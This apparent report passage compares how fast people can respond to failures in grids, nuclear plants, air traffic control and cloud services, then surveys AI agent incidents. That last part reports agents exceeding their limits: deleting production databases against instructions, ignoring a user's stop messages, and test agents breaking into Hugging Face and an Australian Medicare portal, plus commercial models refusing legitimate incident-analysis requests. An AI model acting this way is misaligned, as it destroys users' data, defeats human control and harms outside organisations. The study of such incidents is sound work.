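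In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated that control-room teams diagnose abnormal events badly at first and then improve quickly. They assumed that no team would have a diagnosis after one minute, and put the chance of still not having one at one in ten after ten minutes, one in 100 after 20 and one in 1,000 after 30. The figures rest largely on expert judgement, and Swain and Guttmann thought the 30-minute one could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. These estimates are also for trained crews with written procedures for the accidents they are likely to face. Cloudflare's engineers had no procedure for a malformed feature file, and needed more than two hours to diagnose one in November 2025.

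The rule that safety calculations credit no operator action for an initial period protects against slow responses. It does not forbid operators to act during that period, so they can still promptly do the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Less than three minutes later, the operators cut back the flow because a misleading reading led them to believe there was too much water in the system. They took more than two hours to close off the leak, and part of the reactor core melted.

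Operators sometimes have less time to respond than usual, and sometimes more. In some US reactors, clean water can accidentally dilute the boron that helps control the nuclear reaction. Under US review guidance, 15 minutes between the alarm and the loss of the safety margin is acceptable for most operating conditions, since operators have a clear signal and a simple remedy. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to need no operator action for 72 hours after a design-basis accident, because gravity and natural circulation cool the reactor.

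Time-scale separation failed at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The automatic systems acted fast enough, but they could not keep the plant safe for as long as people needed to restore power. The reactors that were running shut down automatically within seconds of the earthquake on 11 March 2011, but they still gave off heat and needed cooling for days. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake and knocked out most of the emergency power.

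### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Britain's grid went through most of its layers of protection in less than two minutes on a Friday afternoon in 2019. Energy-Storage.news' *Batteries and the blackout* gives the opening sequence. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London just after 16:52:33. A quarter of a second later, the Hornsea offshore wind farm, which had been generating 799 MW, began cutting its output. Within a second, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant had disconnected, removing another 244 MW.

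Many small generators then made the shortage worse by disconnecting. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* explains that some disconnected because of the electrical jolt from the lightning strike, and others because the frequency was falling fast. Their relays treated both as signs that the generator had been cut off from the main grid.

Frequency response, including 475 MW from batteries, stopped the fall at about 49.1 Hz, and the frequency began to recover. About a minute after the lightning strike, a gas turbine at Little Barford failed too. The frequency fell again, to 48.8 Hz, and automatic load shedding cut off 1.1 million customers within 80 seconds of the strike. Human operators made little difference until after the load shedding. According to National Grid ESO, which ran the system at the time, its control room ordered additional generation, which together with the disconnections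 stabilized the grid. The frequency was back to about 50 Hz within ten minutes, and customers had electricity again in less than an hour.

*What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), suggests that load shedding saved the system from complete collapse. That seems likely, since the frequency was still falling and the earlier layers had little capacity left. But MacIver, Bell and Nedd (2021) showed in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* that few or no customers would have lost power if the operator had received more of the frequency response it had bought. In the invented grid, too, a missing quarter of the response was enough to trigger load shedding.

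A smaller lapse shows why the slower human layer has to wait. Ofgem, the energy regulator, later found that two local network companies had begun to reconnect customers before the system operator asked them to. The early reconnection did no harm that day, but if the frequency had not yet recovered, the returning demand could have pushed it down again.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Load shedding also worked as designed in Spain and Portugal in 2025, but the mainland of both countries still lost all power. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, and published its final report in March 2026.

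The cause was high voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally. Unlike a frequency reading, a single voltage reading cannot show the state of the whole grid.

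In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, followed the agreed procedure by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. This stopped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. At 12:32 the voltage was still within limits.

The table follows ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a slide summary of the report. The details of the first minute and the load shedding come from Bialek.

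| Time | Event | Time left until the blackout was complete |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants start to reduce output, by about 500 MW in all; voltage rises | 84 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW | 27 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW | 8 seconds |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW | 7 seconds |
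| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins | 5 seconds |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 3 seconds |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, stops | 0 |

When a plant disconnected, the lines carried less power and the plant stopped absorbing reactive power. Both effects raised the voltage, which made other plants disconnect. The relays that tripped to protect individual plants from damage also spread the failure. According to Bialek, some relays were set to trip at voltages that the rules required the plants to withstand. The cascade was the runaway case in Tikhonov's condition, because the fast part of the system was moving away from any resting point.

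Load shedding was the wrong remedy for the overvoltage. It disconnects customers when frequency is low, and by the time the frequency fell, high voltage had already caused much of the generation to disconnect. Customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it raised the voltage further. Even so, according to Bialek, the investigators found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its defence systems had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. The panel concluded that the defence plans were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse" (quoted in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*).

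The grid had looked well prepared by the usual measures. EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, noted that the grid had enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of two nuclear units, or 2,000 MW, and plenty of energy stored in its rotors. A later commentary, UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), quotes the panel's finding that even much more stored energy would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

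Operators had no realistic chance of stopping the blackout in the last half minute. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier findings, places the point of no return after the third group of disconnections, about 21 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped. Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have brought the voltage down. About 42 percent of their capacity was disconnected at 12:32, but operators had to switch them on by hand and could not do so in time. In France, about half of these coils can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

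The slowest remedy was to start another power plant. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) reports that after the second set of swings, operators called for another gas plant in the south to help control the voltage. The quickest available needed 90 minutes to start. Earlier that day, between 11:04 and 11:09, the voltage had risen by about 30 kilovolts in places, and railway transformers had disconnected at two substations. With hindsight, Red Eléctrica calls this a possible prelude to what happened later. But even if someone had taken it as a warning at 11:09 and ordered the plant at once, it would not have been ready until 12:39, six minutes after the blackout.

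Better automatic protection probably would have stopped the cascade. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented it. The panel recommended switching shunt reactors automatically and having wind and solar plants adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage. Spain had required most of these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less as the voltage rose, although their equipment could have absorbed more. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had identified this problem before the blackout and was waiting for regulators to approve a rule change.

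### What this kind of protection needs

Automatic protection works when engineers know in advance how the system can fail, can measure something that reliably shows the failure has begun, and have a safe state to fall back to. In 2019, Britain's engineers had planned for a shortage of generation and could detect it from grid frequency within seconds, and the grid was stable with 5 percent of its customers disconnected. Trading halts work the same way, with price as the trigger and a closed market as the safe state. Spain also had a safe state, but its load shedding was designed for a different failure and measured the wrong quantity.

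A system that monitors the right quantity can still miss a fast failure if its time limit is too long. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the panel's report, shows that Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above its nominal level for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the high voltage that brought down two national grids did not qualify.

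Networks of AI agents meet these requirements only in part. Engineers know some of the ways agents fail, such as repeating the same action endlessly or spending too much. But developers replace the underlying models every few months, and each new model may fail in new ways. Bialek describes a similar problem in the grid, where traditional power systems took about a hundred years to mature but the software in solar and wind plants is now changing the grid's behaviour faster than engineers can study it. He writes that engineers understand a single plant's controls well, but not what thousands of them do together.

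A measurable trigger is harder to find in a network of agents. It has no equivalent of grid frequency, a single number that can be read anywhere and shows both how large the imbalance is and which way to correct it. Operators can count messages, payments or deleted files per minute, but these counts would only catch an agent doing far too much and would miss one doing the wrong thing at a normal pace. The counts are also local, like voltage, so every one could look acceptable while the network as a whole was failing.

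Whether an agent can stop safely depends on its task. An agent that only summarises documents can stop at any moment. One that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave the database worse off than if it had continued, and other agents may be waiting for its output. Grid operators decide years in advance which customers to disconnect first. A firm that runs hundreds of agents could similarly decide which to stop first, but it would have to know which agents the others depend on.

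A narrow task can meet all of the requirements. If an agent only approves refunds, the likely failure is too many refunds, the trigger is the amount refunded per hour, and the safe state is to hold requests in a queue for a clerk, who can be slow if customers can wait. An agent with an email account, a company credit card and permission to run any program has no such obvious number to measure, and when it stops, its owner may not know what it has left half done.

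## Delays when a failure crosses organisations

Cloudflare's engineers could change any machine in their own network without asking anyone. When a failure involves another organisation's equipment, responders depend on that organisation for information and action, and coordinating with it may take longer than the rest of the response.

When a failure crosses organisations, the response is delayed because responders have to discover that another party is involved, find someone there who can help, agree with that person on what is happening, get authority for a remedy, and act in an order that doesn't make matters worse. Before the 2003 blackout, for example, neighbouring grid operators knew who to call at FirstEnergy but had trouble convincing its staff that anything was wrong.

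Each extra organisation also makes it less likely that everyone needed is available. If five firms each have a 90 percent chance of having the right person on hand, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.

### What it costs to bring people in

Laura Maguire studied this work in her 2020 doctoral thesis at Ohio State University, *Controlling the Costs of Coordination in Large-scale Distributed Software Systems*. She examined real outages at firms that run large online services. Using a method called process tracing, she reconstructed what each person knew and did at each moment from interviews and records such as chat logs.

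Maguire found that coordinating takes attention that the same people need for diagnosis. To bring in an expert, someone has to work out who has the knowledge, check whether that person is free, wait, and then explain the situation, which may change during the explanation. Coordination takes the most effort in harder incidents, which need more people and leave each of them less attention to spare. Skilled responders reduce this work for one another. For example, an engineer may follow the chat before anyone asks for her help, so that she needs no briefing when someone does.

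Many firms put one person, the incident commander, in charge of a response, a practice borrowed from firefighting. Maguire argued that a commander can become a bottleneck when events move quickly, since every decision has to wait for one person to understand it. Engineers then open side conversations to get around the commander, which speeds up their own work but leaves others unaware of it.

Her evidence comes from close reconstructions of a few incidents, so it shows where the time goes better than how many minutes each step takes. The engineers also mostly shared colleagues, chat channels and logs. Responders at separate firms often share none of these, and each firm may have legal or commercial reasons to say little.

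### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States, but a contractor, L3Harris, operates the telecommunications network that carries its radio and radar signals. On 13 November 2026 a fault in that network led to a nationwide ground stop, an order that holds departing flights at their airports. It was the longest since 11 September 2001.

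WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports the account that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. L3Harris technicians tried and failed to install a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. The router then flooded a backup copper line with messages. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That rate, only 200 to 250 a second, was enough to disrupt radio and radar feeds at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at cruising altitude.

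Sources differ on when the ground stop began. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start of the technical problem at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) puts the instability at 3:36 and the order to stop flights at 3:54. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* puts the order at about 3:30, probably because it treats the fault and the order as one event. By ABC's times, the FAA took 18 minutes to order the stop, or about 24 if the problem began at about 3:30.

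According to the Hindustan Times, the FAA stopped flights because it couldn't find the cause of the fault and feared that a centre might lose all communications. Its usual fallback is to shift traffic to a neighbouring facility. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator quoted in WFTV's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*, said this was impossible because the fault had affected both primary and backup systems across the network.

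Lack of authority didn't delay the FAA either. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026), Bedford recalls that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told the team to do what it needed to if it was not completely sure flying was safe. The team therefore didn't have to prove that flying was unsafe before stopping departures, and the FAA didn't need L3Harris's agreement or help to stop them.

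The ground stop helped the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air only by keeping more from taking off. Controllers had to guide those aircraft down using whatever radio and radar still worked. They succeeded only because part of the network was still running.

The repair was much slower. The FAA lifted the stop at 8:15 p.m., four hours and 21 minutes after the time ABC gives for the order. According to an FAA statement quoted in AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation*, L3Harris blocked two sites, El Dorado and one in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised. This remedy was simple, so most of the delay probably came from finding out which sites to block. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds that an FAA employee helped to pinpoint El Dorado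 hours after the trouble began. It also reports that Cisco, which makes the older routers that the flood overwhelmed, concluded in a review that L3Harris had prolonged the disruption by detecting the instability late.

Nearly everyone who has offered an explanation, including Cisco, has an interest in blaming someone else. L3Harris attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, says the device worked as the installer had configured it. The company's chief executive denied that the device was a router, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. Cisco's review found that L3Harris had enabled a broadcasting feature on Juniper devices at the edge of the network, when devices with that feature belong at its centre.

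These accounts conflict less than the companies' tone suggests. A faulty line, a device set to broadcast and older routers that couldn't cope may all have been necessary for the failure. The parties disagree mainly about who should have foreseen the combination. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* noted at the start of December that the FAA had not independently confirmed L3Harris's finding.

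L3Harris (2026) described the investigation as a collaboration with its suppliers and the FAA, but people familiar with a conference call before Thanksgiving told the Wall Street Journal that the companies on it seemed to blame one another. Duffy told a Senate hearing that L3Harris would not hand over its logs from that day, while L3Harris says it gave full access. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?*, which relies on another outlet's report, Duffy said he couldn't demand the logs because the contractor owned them. If the FAA was still arguing about the logs nearly three weeks later, its staff probably couldn't look at them during the first half hour.

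Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, notes that L3Harris did not say in its statement how long it took to trace the flood. That figure would show how much of the four hours went on diagnosis and how much on cautious recovery. The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights that day, though it did not attribute all of them to the stop. Stopping flights early protected passengers' safety, but more passengers were stranded as the repair went on.

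The FAA may also have had trouble identifying which recent change to suspect. Scripps News' *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* describes a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The report criticised the FAA for having no master schedule for more than 11,000 upgrade projects. The auditors worried about projects disrupting traffic, but a single schedule would also help someone quickly work out what changed just before a fault.

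### Dallas, September 2025

A smaller outage 14 months earlier, in September 2025, involved a longer chain of suppliers. A telecommunications failure stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. According to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, the FAA said that data services from the telephone company Frontier had failed several times and that L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked. The FAA had told American Airlines that two cut fibre-optic cables had disabled both the primary and the secondary path.

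American cancelled more than 530 flights that day. It used the FAA's services, and the FAA depended on L3Harris and Frontier, so the airline was losing money because of companies that probably owed it nothing under contract. Its chief operating officer, David Seymour, complained that neither supplier seemed to feel any urgency and that he had found it hard to reach their leaders. Shepardson reported for Reuters during the outage that the FAA was still working with the telephone company to find the cause.

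The airline's difficulty shows that an organisation can suffer most of the harm from a failure while having no direct way to contact anyone who can end it. It doesn't show that the engineers were slow to find one another. Seymour's letter is a complaint from an angry customer who was trying to reach executives rather than technicians, and he acknowledged that the FAA and both suppliers had worked through the night on repairs.

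### Two limits for one power line

On 4 November 2006, neighbouring grid operators in Germany caused a blackout even though they reached each other by telephone within minutes. UCTE, then the association of European grid operators, reconstructed the events in its 2007 final report.

A shipyard asked E.ON Netz, a German grid operator, to switch off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. E.ON planned to do this in the early hours of 5 November. It later agreed to do it three hours earlier, but told neighbouring grid operators only on the evening of 4 November. It switched off the line at about 9:39 p.m. that evening. More power then flowed through other lines, including one between Landesbergen, in E.ON's grid, and Wehrendorf, in RWE's neighbouring grid.

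The two companies had different protection settings at their ends of this line. RWE's safety limit was 1,795 amperes, and its relay would disconnect the line at about 2,100. E.ON's protection was set to act at a higher current, and E.ON's staff had not allowed for the difference when they judged the switching safe. RWE told them its limit at 9:41, two minutes after the switching.

Shortly after 10:05, the current rose above RWE's limit. At 10:08 RWE telephoned E.ON and asked it to act urgently. E.ON's operators decided to connect two sets of conductors at Landesbergen, which they expected to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. They relied on experience instead of a calculation, and in their hurry they did not check the plan with RWE. When they made the connection at 10:10, the current rose by 67 amperes, and the relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line. Other lines then disconnected,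 and in less than half a minute Europe's main grid had split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

UCTE's later simulations showed that E.ON's action was bound to raise the current, so a faster response would have brought the blackout forward. Before E.ON acted, the current was above RWE's safety limit but below the level at which the relay would act, so the operators may well have had a few minutes for a joint calculation. They had already found the right contact and had authority over their own substation, but they failed to agree on the state of a line they shared, and the urgent telephone call made them less likely to stop and check.

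### Legal notice periods

European law requires organisations to report serious incidents, but its deadlines run to hours or days. The table gives three examples.

| EU rule | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for financial firms | within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one a month after that |
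| NIS2 Directive, on network security in essential and important sectors | early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report a month after that |
| AI Act, for providers of high-risk AI systems | within 15 days of becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | a complete report, if the first was incomplete |

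The AI Act's deadlines will matter once its rules for high-risk systems take effect. All three time limits start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident or classifies it, so the time before anyone notices a fault does not count towards them.

The FAA's outage was over in less than five hours, whereas an early warning under NIS2 would not have been due until the next afternoon. The notices mostly serve purposes other than ending an outage, so the deadlines are not necessarily too long. They go to a regulator or a national response team, which usually cannot switch off the faulty equipment. An authority that receives several reports can notice that the firms share a supplier, warn others, offer technical help and later check whether the firms have fixed the problem.

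The NIS2 early warning comes closest to being part of the response. Lawmakers intended it partly to limit the spread of incidents, and the national team should reply within 24 hours where possible. This could help against an attack that moves from firm to firm over several days, but if a failure spreads in minutes, the early warning can only alert organisations that the failure hasn't reached.

A much shorter reporting deadline could slow containment if the engineers who understand the fault have to help write the report. NIS2's preamble warns against letting reporting draw people away from handling the incident. The firms involved need a separate notice from one duty engineer to another, and they are free to agree to give it within minutes. NIS2 requires firms, where appropriate, to tell affected customers without undue delay, but sets no deadline in hours.

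### What customers still have to check

After a supplier recovers, its customers may still not know what state their own work is in. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion piece, follows several organisations affected by the Microsoft 365 outage of 12–13 November 2026. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment and application services closed over the weekend. It reopened them one at a time after checks and had them all working by Monday afternoon, more than two days after Microsoft's stated end of the outage.

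The failure also disrupted other customers. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines for both days because lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents. NHS Supply Chain, which supplies hospitals in England, had delays to inbound orders and home delivery forms, but its warehouses and transport kept running. Its suppliers could use a separate portal, and its staff could telephone its own customers.

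Microsoft could see that its servers were working again, but not which of its customers' transactions had gone through. A buyer can't distinguish an order that never arrived from one that the supplier accepted but whose confirmation got lost. Suppose 1,000 orders are unconfirmed when a connection fails, and the supplier had accepted 300 of them. Resending them all would create 300 duplicates, while resending none would leave 700 orders missing.

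Programmers deal with this by making requests idempotent, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The buyer attaches a unique number to each order, and the supplier ignores any order whose number it has already seen. This works only if the supplier keeps the numbers long enough. If it deletes them after 12 hours and the buyer resends an order after a 24-hour outage, the supplier will process that order a second time.

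A commentator in *Eurasia Review* worries about what AI agents will do in the first minutes after a connection returns. In an invented example, a hospital's purchasing agent has an order marked as awaiting confirmation, although an employee has already phoned the supplier and learned that the boxes are on a truck. If the agent tries again, the hospital may get a second shipment, but stopping every agent could delay supplies that patients urgently need. The commentator proposes that agents may prepare orders but should not place them until a person has compared the buyer's records with the supplier's.

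That is sensible for expensive or irreversible orders, but a firm with thousands of unfinished orders would need a long time to do the comparing by hand. No AI agent caused the Microsoft outage, and the commentator gives no example of an agent placing duplicate orders after it. The checking in Hamilton did happen, though, and a council with agents handling its payments would probably have had more to check.

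### When the arrangements already exist

Organisations can respond together quickly if they agree before a failure who may decide and how to reach one another. US stock exchanges no longer have to negotiate during a crash, because a common rule halts trading on all of them. The FAA could stop the country's departures in under half an hour because airlines already took orders from its command centre. According to Boston 25 News' *DOT Secretary Sean Duffy keeps blaming L3Harris after FAA ground stop*, Bedford asked for a call with the airlines' chief executives within about half an hour of the stop beginning, and held several more that evening. The calls didn't help anyone find the router, but they meant that the airlines didn't each have to find someone to ask.

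The same command centre had acted quickly on 11 September 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. It stopped all departures a little over 20 minutes after the second aircraft hit the World Trade Center. At about 9:42 a.m., its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft over the country to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order, but about 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

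Coordination between the FAA and the military went much worse that morning. The procedure for requesting fighter aircraft ran up through FAA headquarters and the Pentagon to the office of the defence secretary, and then back down to the pilots. Controllers in Boston bypassed it and telephoned the regional air defence centre, which gave the military nine minutes' notice of the first hijacked aircraft, but the military had no advance notice of the other three. Sliney's order went through channels that controllers and airlines used every day, while the hijacking procedure was written for hijackings that left time to go through the chain of command.

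## How much time people had in recorded AI agent incidents

The evidence about AI agents is newer and less exact than the evidence about markets, grids and cloud services. It comes mostly from press reports and developers' own accounts, which tend to give dates rather than exact times. It doesn't include two well-known failures of November 2026, the FAA ground stop and the Microsoft 365 outage, because officials found no AI involvement in either.

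### What a collection of 695 incidents counts

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) classifies 695 incidents in which something went wrong between a person and an AI agent. It defines "agent" broadly enough to include companion chatbots and smart speakers.

Wang and colleagues started from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which summarise press reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. On 17 June 2026 the two held 3,754 records. The researchers searched them for the names of 98 agent products, for the databases' own "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against its sources and rejected 255, because the record did not concern a real agent, the agent had done no actual harm, or the harm had not come from its dealings with people.

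They then assigned each incident to one or more of 12 failure modes and recorded how independently the agent was working. Low autonomy meant that a person took part in every step, and high autonomy meant that the agent led while the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. To test the method, two researchers separately coded 139 of the incidents. They agreed almost completely on autonomy and fairly well on the failure modes.

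Three of the modes bear on response time. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy | Share of all 242 high-autonomy incidents | Share of all 453 low-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention: people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect | 60 | 54 | 22% | 1% |
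| Intervention or handoff failure: someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and it didn't work | 42 | 17 | 7% | 6% |
| Failure goes undetected: nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 38 | 16% | 25% |

In 54 of the 60 incidents where people had no time to step in, the agent was working on its own. This does not show how often agents working on their own leave people no time. Of the 42 failed attempts to stop an agent, 17 involved a highly autonomous agent. Most of the other 25 were cases such as a chatbot that carried on after its user objected.

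The figure of 54 also follows partly from the definitions. A person who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object, so a case with no such chance will tend to count as high autonomy.

Even the 22 percent is not a failure rate. Wang and colleagues couldn't calculate one because nobody records how many tasks agents carry out, including the uneventful ones. They also excluded cases that did no harm, so their collection, like public reports of cloud outages, leaves out failures that were stopped in time. They say their counts describe what gets reported, not how often each failure happens.

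The collection doesn't include even all the reported incidents. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents in all. The record runs from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy cases come mostly from the later years, so comparing the two autonomy levels partly means comparing old products with new ones.

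Neither database records how much time passed between a person's last involvement and the harm. For durations, one has to look at individual cases.

### Failures inside one organisation

In the shortest of Wang and colleagues' examples, a coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor took about nine seconds to delete the main database and backups of a company called PocketOS. A driver can take back the wheel in that time, but an engineer who isn't watching can't notice a deletion, understand it and interrupt it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's database even though he had told it to make no changes. He also found out afterwards.

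A director of AI alignment at Meta was watching when an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, began deleting the email in her inbox. She repeatedly messaged it to stop, with no effect, and she could not shut it down from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. She recognized the problem almost immediately, but stopping the agent took longer because it received her messages as further instructions and the control that worked was on another computer.

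The third case is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked a 13-hour AWS disruption in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, which had reportedly deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It said the disruption affected a single cost-reporting service in one region, and it denied the newspaper's report of a second such event. Wang and colleagues, whose taxonomy is built on press reports, give the newspaper's version, including the second event, without mentioning Amazon's objections.

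The two accounts differ more about blame than about events, since an agent can only misuse permissions that somebody has given it. We can learn little about response time from the 13 hours, because neither account divides them into stages, and in most of the large cloud outages engineers noticed a problem within minutes and spent the rest of the time on diagnosis and repair.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

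In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing or training had got into other people's computer systems. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The dates for the Australian case come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. A dash means no date is available.

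| Developer and affected party | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected party noticed | When the developer told it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI; Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, and the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | before 16 July, when it published a notice | 20 July |
| OpenAI; Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | by 12 August | never, until told | 10 September |
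| Anthropic; three organisations | from April | 23–24 July | two never, until told; the third — | 27 July, though it had not reached the third by 30 July |
| Google; three companies | May | — | — | — |

The only source for the Google row is a press report, The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, which mentions that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a test. Meta has also acknowledged a breach during testing.

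### Hugging Face: alerts two weeks before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted too quickly for a human reviewer to assess each action. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of them on 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. Many agents were working at once, so a single agent was slower than that.

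The damage grew much more slowly. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents took just under 13 hours to go from a single foothold to control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. A security team could have limited the attack in that time if an alert had reached someone early. But 11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

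It isn't clear exactly when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Its notice of Thursday 16 July says "earlier this week", which would normally mean Monday the 13th or later. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on the 13th, Hugging Face must have detected it around the 11th. It therefore took between a few hours and about two days to detect the attack. Either way, it was by far the quickest of the organisations in the table, and the only one known to have noticed without being told.

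Hugging Face also used AI to speed up its diagnosis. Language models sorted through a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company says took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked requests that contained real attack data, so it switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, had its first relevant alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Its responders traced the alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded an internal service, a second alert led responders to clear evidence of a compromise. They took the service offline that day and added restrictions. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the 8th agents were reaching the internet again.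 (One internal team had seen unauthorised internet access as early as 26 May, a point also relevant to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).)

OpenAI had detected a problem but had not diagnosed it well enough to stop it. Its report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise at the time the significance of how the agents were communicating, and that with hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In the on-call staff's defence, I would not put too much weight on the decision of 27 June alone, because the activity returned within about a day of the evaluations restarting, even with the new restrictions.

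The next alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI began containing the activity within hours. The next day, its staff contacted Hugging Face about a finding from their investigation, and the two companies then realised they were investigating the same incident. Three days earlier, OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement, on 21 July, that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity by the time the two companies' teams made contact. The unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say the same.

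### Medicare: 88 days from access to confirmation

The Australian case was a much smaller breach with a much longer delay. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics at about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or retained any access.

Information Age's timeline makes it possible to divide up the 88 days before the Australian agency concerned, Services Australia, confirmed the problem:

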